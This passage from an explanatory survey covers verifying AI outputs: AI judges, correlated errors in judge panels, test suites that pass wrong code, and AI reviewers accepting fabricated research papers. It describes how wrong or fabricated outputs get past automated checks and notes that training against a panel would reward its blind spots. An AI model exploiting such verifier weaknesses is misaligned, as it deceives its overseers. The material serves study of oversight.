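Another approach is to submit the highest-scoring sample instead of any accepted one. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing by a score combined from many weak verifiers gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for AI judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right about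 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge (46–49%).

### Asking the judge again

If one verdict is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask for several verdicts on each sample and take the majority. Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k verdicts accepts correct and wrong answers. The ceiling becomes

$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k + (1-p)F_k} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F_k}{T_k}}$$

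so for a given task it depends only on the ratio F_k/T_k. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling exactly when F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1, which is the condition on voting from the first section.

For example, suppose that a fifth of wrong answers fool a judge 60% of the time and the rest never do, while correct answers pass 90% of the time. One call accepts 12% of wrong answers, and with p = 0.2 the ceiling is 65%. With very many calls, the majority accepts every correct answer but also all of the deceptive fifth. True acceptances grow by a factor of 1.11 and false ones by 1.67, so the ceiling drops to 56%. The decline is gradual, with the ceiling still at 65% for three calls and at 63% for nine.

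A higher false acceptance rate doesn't by itself lower the ceiling. If the judge in this example were so strict that it passed only 55% of correct answers, very many calls would raise that rate by a factor of 1.82, and the ceiling would rise from 53% to 56%.

Iyengar tested this condition on published verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each call going to a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.026). So the condition held, and nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. But overall the eight extra calls neither helped nor hurt much. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

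They were useless because the judges accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of the eight judges, and no majority vote among those judges can reliably catch them. The next case shows how to express this overlap as an effective number of votes.

On GPQA, the same panel worked as intended. Nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%, and raised the ceiling for 86% of questions. Success improved by 1.2 points with four samples per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

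Predicting that gain from the judges' overall τ and f gave 10 points with 64 samples, about twice the real figure, because how often the judges accepted right and wrong answers varied with question difficulty. Using each question's own rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

### Stronger models and false passes

Stroebl's team found that weaker models have more false passes. Iyengar used the HumanEval and MBPP programs that the team had released and reports that stronger models have more, though he describes his result as a replication of theirs. Both findings can be right, because the two studies measure different things.

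Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong (one minus the precision), while Iyengar measured f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o, and 17 models ranked by f were in almost exactly the same order as when ranked by accuracy.

Suppose a weak and a strong model have these values of f, and the weak one gets 10% of its programs right while the strong one gets 85% right. Each writes 1,000 programs, and the tests accept all the correct ones.

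| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and passing | Share of wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 900 | 14 | 1.5% | 12% |
| Strong | 850 | 150 | 47 | 31% | 5% |

A passing program from the strong model is more likely to be correct, but the tests catch a much smaller share of the strong model's errors. This may be partly because a strong model seldom makes the crude mistakes that any test would catch, so more of its errors involve unusual inputs that the short test suite doesn't cover.

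AI verifiers have the same difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For each subject, they compared the generators on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which the verifier could notice. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

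As a result, checking helps weaker generators more. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Over whole collections of problems, the gaps between most pairs of models shrank by 30–50%. These results are more favorable to small models than Stroebl's but don't contradict them, since a smaller model can come close to a somewhat larger one and still have a ceiling below a much stronger one.

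### Measuring the verifier again

A fixed check therefore needs new measurements whenever the generator changes. In the table above, a developer who measured f = 1.5% on the weak model and then switched to the strong one would expect about two false passes among the strong model's 150 wrong programs, but the same tests would pass 47 of them.

Many reward models give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. The difference at the fixed threshold arose mostly because the stronger model's answers scored higher overall, whether right or wrong. Developers can't correct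 for this with a test suite that returns only pass or fail, because it has no threshold to adjust.

Han argues that a verifier should be measured on errors its own generator makes, because it can be excellent at spotting random or artificial mistakes and still miss the ones that generator tends to make.

Iyengar proposes labeling a small pilot set of tasks, estimating the quantities in the formula from it, and using those estimates to decide how many samples to draw, from which models, and how much to check each one. On tasks outside the pilot, these choices came within 0.8 points of the best available in hindsight. Simple rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking nine judges, each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

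Sometimes it was best not to check at all. For an AI agent with a single attempt at each software problem, filtering its work through an AI verifier reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct work and the agent could not try again. This comparison counts a wrong submission as no worse than an empty one. With a penalty for false passes, the filter could still be worth using. The pilot also has to resemble the later systems being forecast. When it contained only the oldest of 175 agent systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones unless the pilot was large.

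All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are correct. In the software problems, which came from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, an output counted as correct if it passed a test suite. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests are wrong, which inflated the success rates of the tools it studied by 6.4 percentage points on average. Running all the developers' own tests would have missed half of the 22 wrong changes the paper examined.

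METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that human maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

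Maintainers can refuse working code for being badly written, so this doesn't mean that half of the passing changes were wrong. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that, unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

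## Nine AI judges that carry about two votes

The eight AI judges in the resampling experiments often accepted the same wrong answers. Judges from different companies might make different mistakes. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Their nine verdicts carried about as much information as two independent ones.

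### The test

The judges worked on *natural language inference*, which means deciding how one sentence relates to another. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is making music" follows, "Nobody is on the stage" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" could be true or false. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use these three categories. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

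For each item, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Each test used 1,000 items. People largely agreed on a third of them, disagreed somewhat on another third, and disagreed a lot on the rest.

### The effective number of votes

The calculation starts from φ (phi), the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 when their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. On MNLI, φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. For example, two judges who are each wrong on 320 of 1,000 items would both be wrong on about 102 items if their errors were independent, but on about 187 if φ were 0.391.

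Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of their error by k. If every pair of judges has correlation φ, the variance of the average is instead

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr]$$

where σ² is the variance for a single judge. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. Setting the expression above equal to σ²/n_eff gives

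$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household tell a pollster less than ten interviews with strangers.

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so n_eff is 2.18. Three judges would give 1.68 and five would give 1.95. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of judges at this correlation would equal three independent ones. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding judges. If φ fell to 0.2, nine judges would equal about 3.5 independent ones.

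### The panel against its best member

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had erred independently. To do this, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and then simulated independent votes at those rates. A fourth test used RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers and the right choice is fixed in advance.

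| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Independent votes (simulated) | Shortfall | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 points | 1.99 |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Someone without labelled data wouldn't know which to choose. The panel also beat the average judge, which was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI items.

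All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. When at least one judge dissented, the panel was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but about one in eleven was still wrong. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any test. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

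Picking judges from different companies didn't help much. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, presumably because it often made the same errors as Claude and GPT-4o.

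One reason for caution about these numbers is that "correct" here means the answer most people gave, and some of the items are ambiguous. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the human labels matched the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" are probably defensible readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain why the panel was worth so few votes. It was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a human majority.

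Second, nobody wrote these sentences to fool a judge, but training a generator to win the panel's approval would reward errors that most of the judges miss.

### Why the errors are shared

A study of many more models suggests that this overlap is normal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

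Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would presumably cluster on them too. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture or a similar size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than less accurate ones.

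Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the models give to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

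A likely reason for this trend is that as models improve, they make fewer careless mistakes, which vary from model to model, and the questions they still miss are increasingly those with an attractive wrong answer. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, since two strong models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly will count as sharing an error.

Shared knowledge is probably not the only cause. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The researchers attribute this to tendencies the models acquired in similar training.

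Shared errors also distort AI judges' scores. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it marks the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the analysis controlled for accuracy.

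### Polling at 25 times the cost

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether many more votes could make up for shared errors. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and future events, and collected 25 answers per question from each model. Polling one model costs 25 times as much as asking it once, and polling all five produces 125 votes per question.

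None of the five voting rules tested was consistently better than a single answer. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because confidence predicted agreement with other answers nearly as well as it predicted correctness. Another rule picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted. It works when a minority knows both the right answer and what everyone else will get wrong, but these models rarely included such a minority.

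On the expert questions, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. A majority vote can't be expected to help there, because Condorcet's theorem implies that when independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

Three of the test sets had only 100 questions each, and the expert set had 35. A score on 100 questions is typically uncertain by eight to ten points either way, so the study is good evidence against a large, reliable gain from polling but could easily have missed a modest one. Some individual scores did improve, such as GPT-OSS-20B's on the general facts, which rose from 74% to 80%.

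### Two panels that worked

Other panels have done much better. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies each solved a problem once, without seeing any other model's work. Their most common answer determined which of twelve candidate solutions from a single model the system would submit.

The panel beat a majority vote among the twelve candidates on all seven benchmarks, although some of the differences were small. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single model scoring the candidates did worse than the panel on every benchmark. The panel also did at least as well as four reward models trained to score solutions, though its lead over the best of them on MATH-500 (96.6% against 95.6%) was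 small enough to be due to chance.

The second success comes from a test of models that answer questions about images. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) needed to mark a very large number of free-form answers, so they gave eleven open models the reference answer and asked whether each response matched it. On 400 conversations that two people had also marked, the majority verdict agreed with the human verdict 96.0% of the time. The best single judge agreed 92.5% of the time, and the comparison if anything favors that judge, because the researchers could identify it only afterwards.

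### What separates the results

Liu's panel succeeded even though its errors were more correlated than those of Kohli's panel, with an average φ of 0.47 compared with 0.39. But φ records only whether two models are both wrong, not whether they give the same wrong answer. If two of five models find the right number and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right number wins. If the five are voting to accept or reject, the three wrong models all give the same verdict and outvote the other two.

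Liu's formula for unanimous errors shows how much this matters. It uses three measured quantities: the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. For M models, the chance that all of them give that same wrong answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

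The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they are then wrong in the same way. (The k here is a constant set by the correlation, not the number of judges.)

If four models are each right half the time and ρ = 0.47, all four are wrong on 26% of problems, compared with 6% if they were independent. An accept-or-reject verdict can be wrong in only one way, so s is 1 and the models agree on the wrong answer in all of those cases. When s is 0.5 and the other wrong answers are all different, they agree on a wrong answer on 1.6% of problems.

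The results for unanimous panels fit this explanation. On MATH-500, where answers can take many forms, Liu's four models agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, they were right only 70.2% of the time when they all agreed. Models can give the same wrong answer in mathematics too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

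Models share some errors even when the possible answers are unlimited. Every model on Liu's panel was marked wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of these were marking faults, and the other four came from conventions or assumptions the models shared. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram.

The studies also use different comparisons. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, whereas Liu mostly compared it with repeated samples from one model, which are easier to beat. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On the AIME problems, removing either of two models from the panel would have raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%.

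Teja's experiment gave the judges the reference answer, so shared misconceptions about the subject mattered much less. The remaining errors came largely from the judges' individual biases, which a majority vote is good at cancelling. One judge accepted 40% of all responses and another 72%, and each was slightly too lenient on its own responses.

In Liu's method, the models also never read the candidate solutions, so a persuasive candidate can't influence them. However, they must be able to solve the problem themselves and produce answers that a program can compare. This is reasonable for a competition problem with a numerical answer, but much harder for a research paper or a long proof, where a panel usually has to read the submission and say yes or no.

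### Why the error rate needs outside truth

Suppose a panel unanimously accepts 3,000 of 10,000 outputs and unanimously rejects the rest. Its precision is 100% if exactly those 3,000 are correct, but 33% if only 1,000 of them are correct and the other 2,000 are convincing errors. The votes are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the votes alone. Methods like Dawid–Skene produce an estimate anyway by assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed.

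The only way to find out is to compare some of the outputs with outside evidence. In the second case, checking 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs would give an estimate of about 33%, plus or minus nine points. Similarly, Liu says that a panel can choose answers without labelled data, but that predicting how often the panel will be right takes a few hundred labelled problems from the same subject.

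One way to reduce this labelling is to have an AI judge mark everything, measure its errors on a small sample with known answers, and correct the overall result. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on how much labelling this can save. As Kohli reports the result, if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the required number of true labels by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge. The limit is serious for the newest models because there may be no stronger model to judge them.

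### Sending agreement to a grounded check

Many systems check an item more closely only when their judges disagree. This saves effort but misses every error on which the judges agree. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes a test for when agreement itself should trigger a closer check.

Their method first runs the panel on claims known to be false and measures the *false-consensus lift* and the correlation between the judges' misses. The lift is the rate at which all the judges accept the same false claim, divided by the rate expected if their errors were independent. Three judges who each miss a fifth of the false claims would all miss the same one 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, so an observed rate of 8% would be a lift of 10. The method flags the panel as risky if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and a statistical test shows that chance is an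 unlikely explanation. Every claim that a flagged panel accepts then goes back to the same judges along with a trusted reference.

Zhou and Lin tried this with three fairly small models on factual claims, and made some of the claims false by changing a number or a name. The correlation was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names, with lifts of about 3 and 18 respectively. When the judges could see the references, they no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims.

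The improvement comes from the references. Once the method has flagged a panel, it does the same thing as a rule to check everything the panel accepts, so the measurement only helps decide whether those checks are worth doing. On a control set, the method correctly did not flag the panel, which avoided looking up references for about 28% of the claims and raised the false acceptance rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

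This saving is useful but depends on labelled examples that resemble the claims the panel will later check. Zhou and Lin warn that an old all-clear can become unreliable when the claims change, and they offer no guarantee about the error rate. When the method used references from an automatic search instead of trusted ones, it still reduced false acceptances but approved fewer true claims.

### When agents copy one another

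So far the judges have voted separately. Judges who see one another's verdicts can be misled by false ones. In a group of AI agents that keep updating their records from each other, false verdicts can also undo a correction soon after someone makes it.

Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, analyses a simple version of this problem. There are 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. At each ordinary update, a randomly chosen copy takes the majority value of three random readings from the group. At a grounded check, a randomly chosen copy gets the true value instead. If x is the share of wrong copies, an ordinary update writes the wrong value with probability

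$$3x^2 - 2x^3$$

which is about 96% at the start. A single corrected copy is therefore likely to become wrong again at its next update.

Copying tends to spread the error when more than half the group is wrong, and the truth when less than half is, so the timing of checks matters. In a large group that starts out mostly wrong, checks spread evenly over time can't break the false consensus unless they make up more than one in nine updates. If ordinary updates are paused and the checks are done in one burst, a number that would fail when spread out can bring the share who are wrong below half.

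For the 16 copies, nine random checks are enough on average to bring the share that are wrong below one half. A 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23 checks, partly because random checks sometimes hit copies that are already correct, and partly because a group just below one half can easily drift back above it. If the system can track which copies it has checked, 16 checks correct them all. Where possible, Gupta recommends writing one verified value to every copy at once, which takes a single lookup.

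It is less clear whether timing matters this much for real language models. Gupta collected 13,392 model responses and compared several schedules with the same number of checks, but none of the four comparisons showed a clear difference.

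## Peer review of machine-written research

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could compare each verdict with a known answer, but journals and conferences have no such answer for new research. They send each manuscript to several experts, and an editor decides based on their reviews. Reviewers mostly read the text and rarely repeat the experiments it describes, so peer review is largely a plausibility check by a committee. Some authors now have AI write their papers, and some reviewers have AI write their reviews.

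### Longer queues

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains why this growth makes reviewing noisier, even with more than 20,000 reviewers. The organisers had to appoint many first-time area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, and experts on new topics are scarce. Some reviewers raised a paper's score just to end a long exchange with its authors, then were silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

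Two other AI conferences are about as big. AAAI put 22,977 papers through full review for its 2026 meeting. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, about four reviews per person.

Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, judged only 9% of the ICLR submissions to be more than half AI text. It found more AI in the reviews, of which about 21% looked fully AI-generated and over half showed some sign of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). If each paper gets four reviews and the AI-generated ones are spread at random, 61% of papers would have at least one and 20% at least two. Two reviews from similar models probably carry less information than two independent ones, as with the panel of nine judges.

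Human reviewers were inconsistent long before machine-written research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarise two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, they have only 12 or 13 acceptances in common, compared with about six if they chose at random.

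Rejecting machine-written papers before review can shorten the queue. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) under a rule that people must substantially write the final paper. It asked the people who submitted another 123 papers for evidence of their own work. This saves reviewers' time, but it screens papers by who wrote the text, and people can write wrong papers without AI.

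### A journal studies its own submissions

In *More Versus Better*, published in the management journal *Organization Science*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal since 2021 and 10,389 reviews, using Pangram to estimate how much of each text came from AI. Submissions were 42% higher in the two years after November 2023 than in the period from January 2022 to November 2023. They call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out about halfway through it, so the full rise may be larger.

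Almost all the extra submissions had signs of AI writing, while the number of submissions with few or no such signs fell. The increase was steeper at business schools that had earlier raised their output in response to a ranking based on publication counts. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, grouped by the AI score of their abstracts.

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
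|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

In the lowest group, editors handled about eight papers for each one they invited back, compared with about 32 in the highest. To keep up, the journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

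So far the screening seems to work, in that nearly all the articles the journal publishes still look human-written. However, the study compares papers by editors' decisions, and nobody established which papers were wrong, so it can't give a false acceptance rate. It also doesn't show that AI makes a given author's work worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The overall link may exist because people with weaker papers use AI more.

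More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews also show some AI use. The AI-heavy reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same manuscript, even after allowing for each reviewer's habits. This is worrying if peer review is meant to catch fabricated or mistaken results. The AI-heavy reviews had no detectable effect on decisions, and Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring them.

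A rejected paper can go to another journal. If a wrong paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each journal, and the decisions are independent, five attempts give it a 41% chance of at least one acceptance. Gartenberg and colleagues traced the papers they had rejected and found that 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores. That is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and many rejected papers may still be under review elsewhere.

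### Citations that nobody looked up

A company that sells AI detection has reported fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Each paper had at least three reviewers. The company benefits from finding such cases, and a false reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. Still, it is about the easiest kind of error to catch by checking sources outside the paper, since anyone can search for the title.

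Reviewers presumably missed the fabricated references because they didn't look them up. Checking a paper with 50 references would take 50 minutes at one minute each. For all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions, that would be about 18,000 hours with one reviewer per paper. Adding reviewers who also skip this step doesn't help. A program could do most of the checking cheaply.

Reviewers can check whether a paper's references exist, but an AI system can run the same check before submitting. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI system that wrote research papers looked up its own references and removed those it couldn't verify. It never ran the experiments, so the results it reported were predictions. A clean list of references is therefore weak evidence that the findings are real.

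### Papers without experiments

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that were all fabricated. GPT-5 wrote papers on 25 topics in AI research without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then each scored every paper once. They saw only the paper and couldn't run code. The average of their three scores decided whether the panel accepted the paper.

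To set the threshold, Jiang and colleagues ran the same panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen to match the conference's mix of scores and outcomes. A threshold of 7 out of 10 brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of 31.7%. They also used a more lenient threshold of 6.67, because papers scoring at least that high had an estimated 50% or better chance of having been accepted by the human reviewers.

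The six sets of fabricated papers differed in how the generator presented its claims. Depending on the set, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the papers at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the more lenient one. Every set's acceptance rate was at least as high as the target rate for real submissions.

If one submission in ten were fabricated, and the panel accepted 31.7% of genuine papers and 67% of fabricated ones, about 19% of the accepted papers would be fabricated, nearly twice their share of submissions. With the set of fabricated papers that the panel accepted least often, the share would stay at about 10%, as if the panel had picked papers at random.

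The generator was given no information about the reviewers and none of their comments, so these rates don't include any gain from optimising against the panel. But no human reviewer judged the fabricated papers, so the rates don't show how many a real conference would accept. All three reviewing models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

At least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about research integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the set, and that reviewer was usually o3. But o3 gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. For o4-mini, the range was 50% to 100%, though it flagged only a handful of papers in each set.

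Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrules the flag. How well this would work depends on how often the models flag genuine papers. To measure this, they asked each model to label 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions, either as part of a normal review or as its only task.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
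|---|---|---|---|
| o3, during a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, only task | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, during a review | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, only task | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, during a review | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, only task | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Only o3 did clearly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and only when it also wrote a review. Even then, its flags would be hard to use, because if one submission in ten were fabricated, about 83% of the papers it flagged would be genuine. A senior reviewer would have to clear roughly five genuine papers for each fabrication caught.

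### Did the integrity check backfire?

The panel accepted more papers when the models had to check for fabrication during review. On the mixed set of 100 papers, acceptances rose from 28 to 44 at the stricter threshold and from 37 to 58 at the lenient one. Jiang and colleagues call this paradoxical and take it as a sign that integrity concerns have little influence on scores.

But half of those papers were genuine, and the paper doesn't report how many of the extra acceptances were. The check increased the share of accepted papers that were genuine if all 16 extra acceptances at the stricter threshold were genuine, but did harm if they were all fabricated. Without that breakdown, the rise in acceptances is weak evidence for or against the check.

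Without the check, the panel also accepted only 28 of the 100 papers, whereas the earlier acceptance rates for the two kinds of paper would have given about 40. The mixed set may therefore differ from the main experiment in some way that the averages don't show. The evidence that reviewers raise concerns and then give accepting scores is sounder, because it comes from the main experiment, where every paper was fabricated.

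### What more reviewers converge on

*BadScientist* also contains a theorem about averaging reviewers' scores, which it uses to justify a panel of three. In its simplest form, for M independent reviewers with equal weight, the theorem says

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \le e^{-3Md^2/(6s^2+2Rd)}$$

where s² is the variance of a single reviewer's score and R is the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores. The last quantity, d, is the distance between the threshold and the score that the reviewers would give on average if they could review the paper endlessly. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as M grows, so a large enough panel almost never errs.

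The theorem doesn't guard against bad papers, because it defines the right decision as accepting whenever the reviewers' own long-run average is above the threshold, whether or not the paper is sound. If the reviewers all tend to overrate a fabricated paper, accepting it counts as correct.

Suppose the threshold is 7 and reviewers' scores for a paper roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A polished fabrication averages 7.5 and a sound but plain paper averages 6.5.

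| Reviewers | Polished fabrication accepted | Sound but plain paper accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% |
| 9 | 93% | 7% |
| 25 | 99% | 1% |

By the theorem's definition, the panel of 25 is 99% reliable on both papers. (The formula itself is very cautious here. On a scale of 1 to 10, it guarantees only that three reviewers err at most 86% of the time, when the actual figure is 19%.)

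Jiang and colleagues checked the theorem on 5,000 simulated papers and found error rates well below the bound. The simulation couldn't have revealed what happens when reviewers tend to overrate the same things, because it gave them only random errors around a known quality score.

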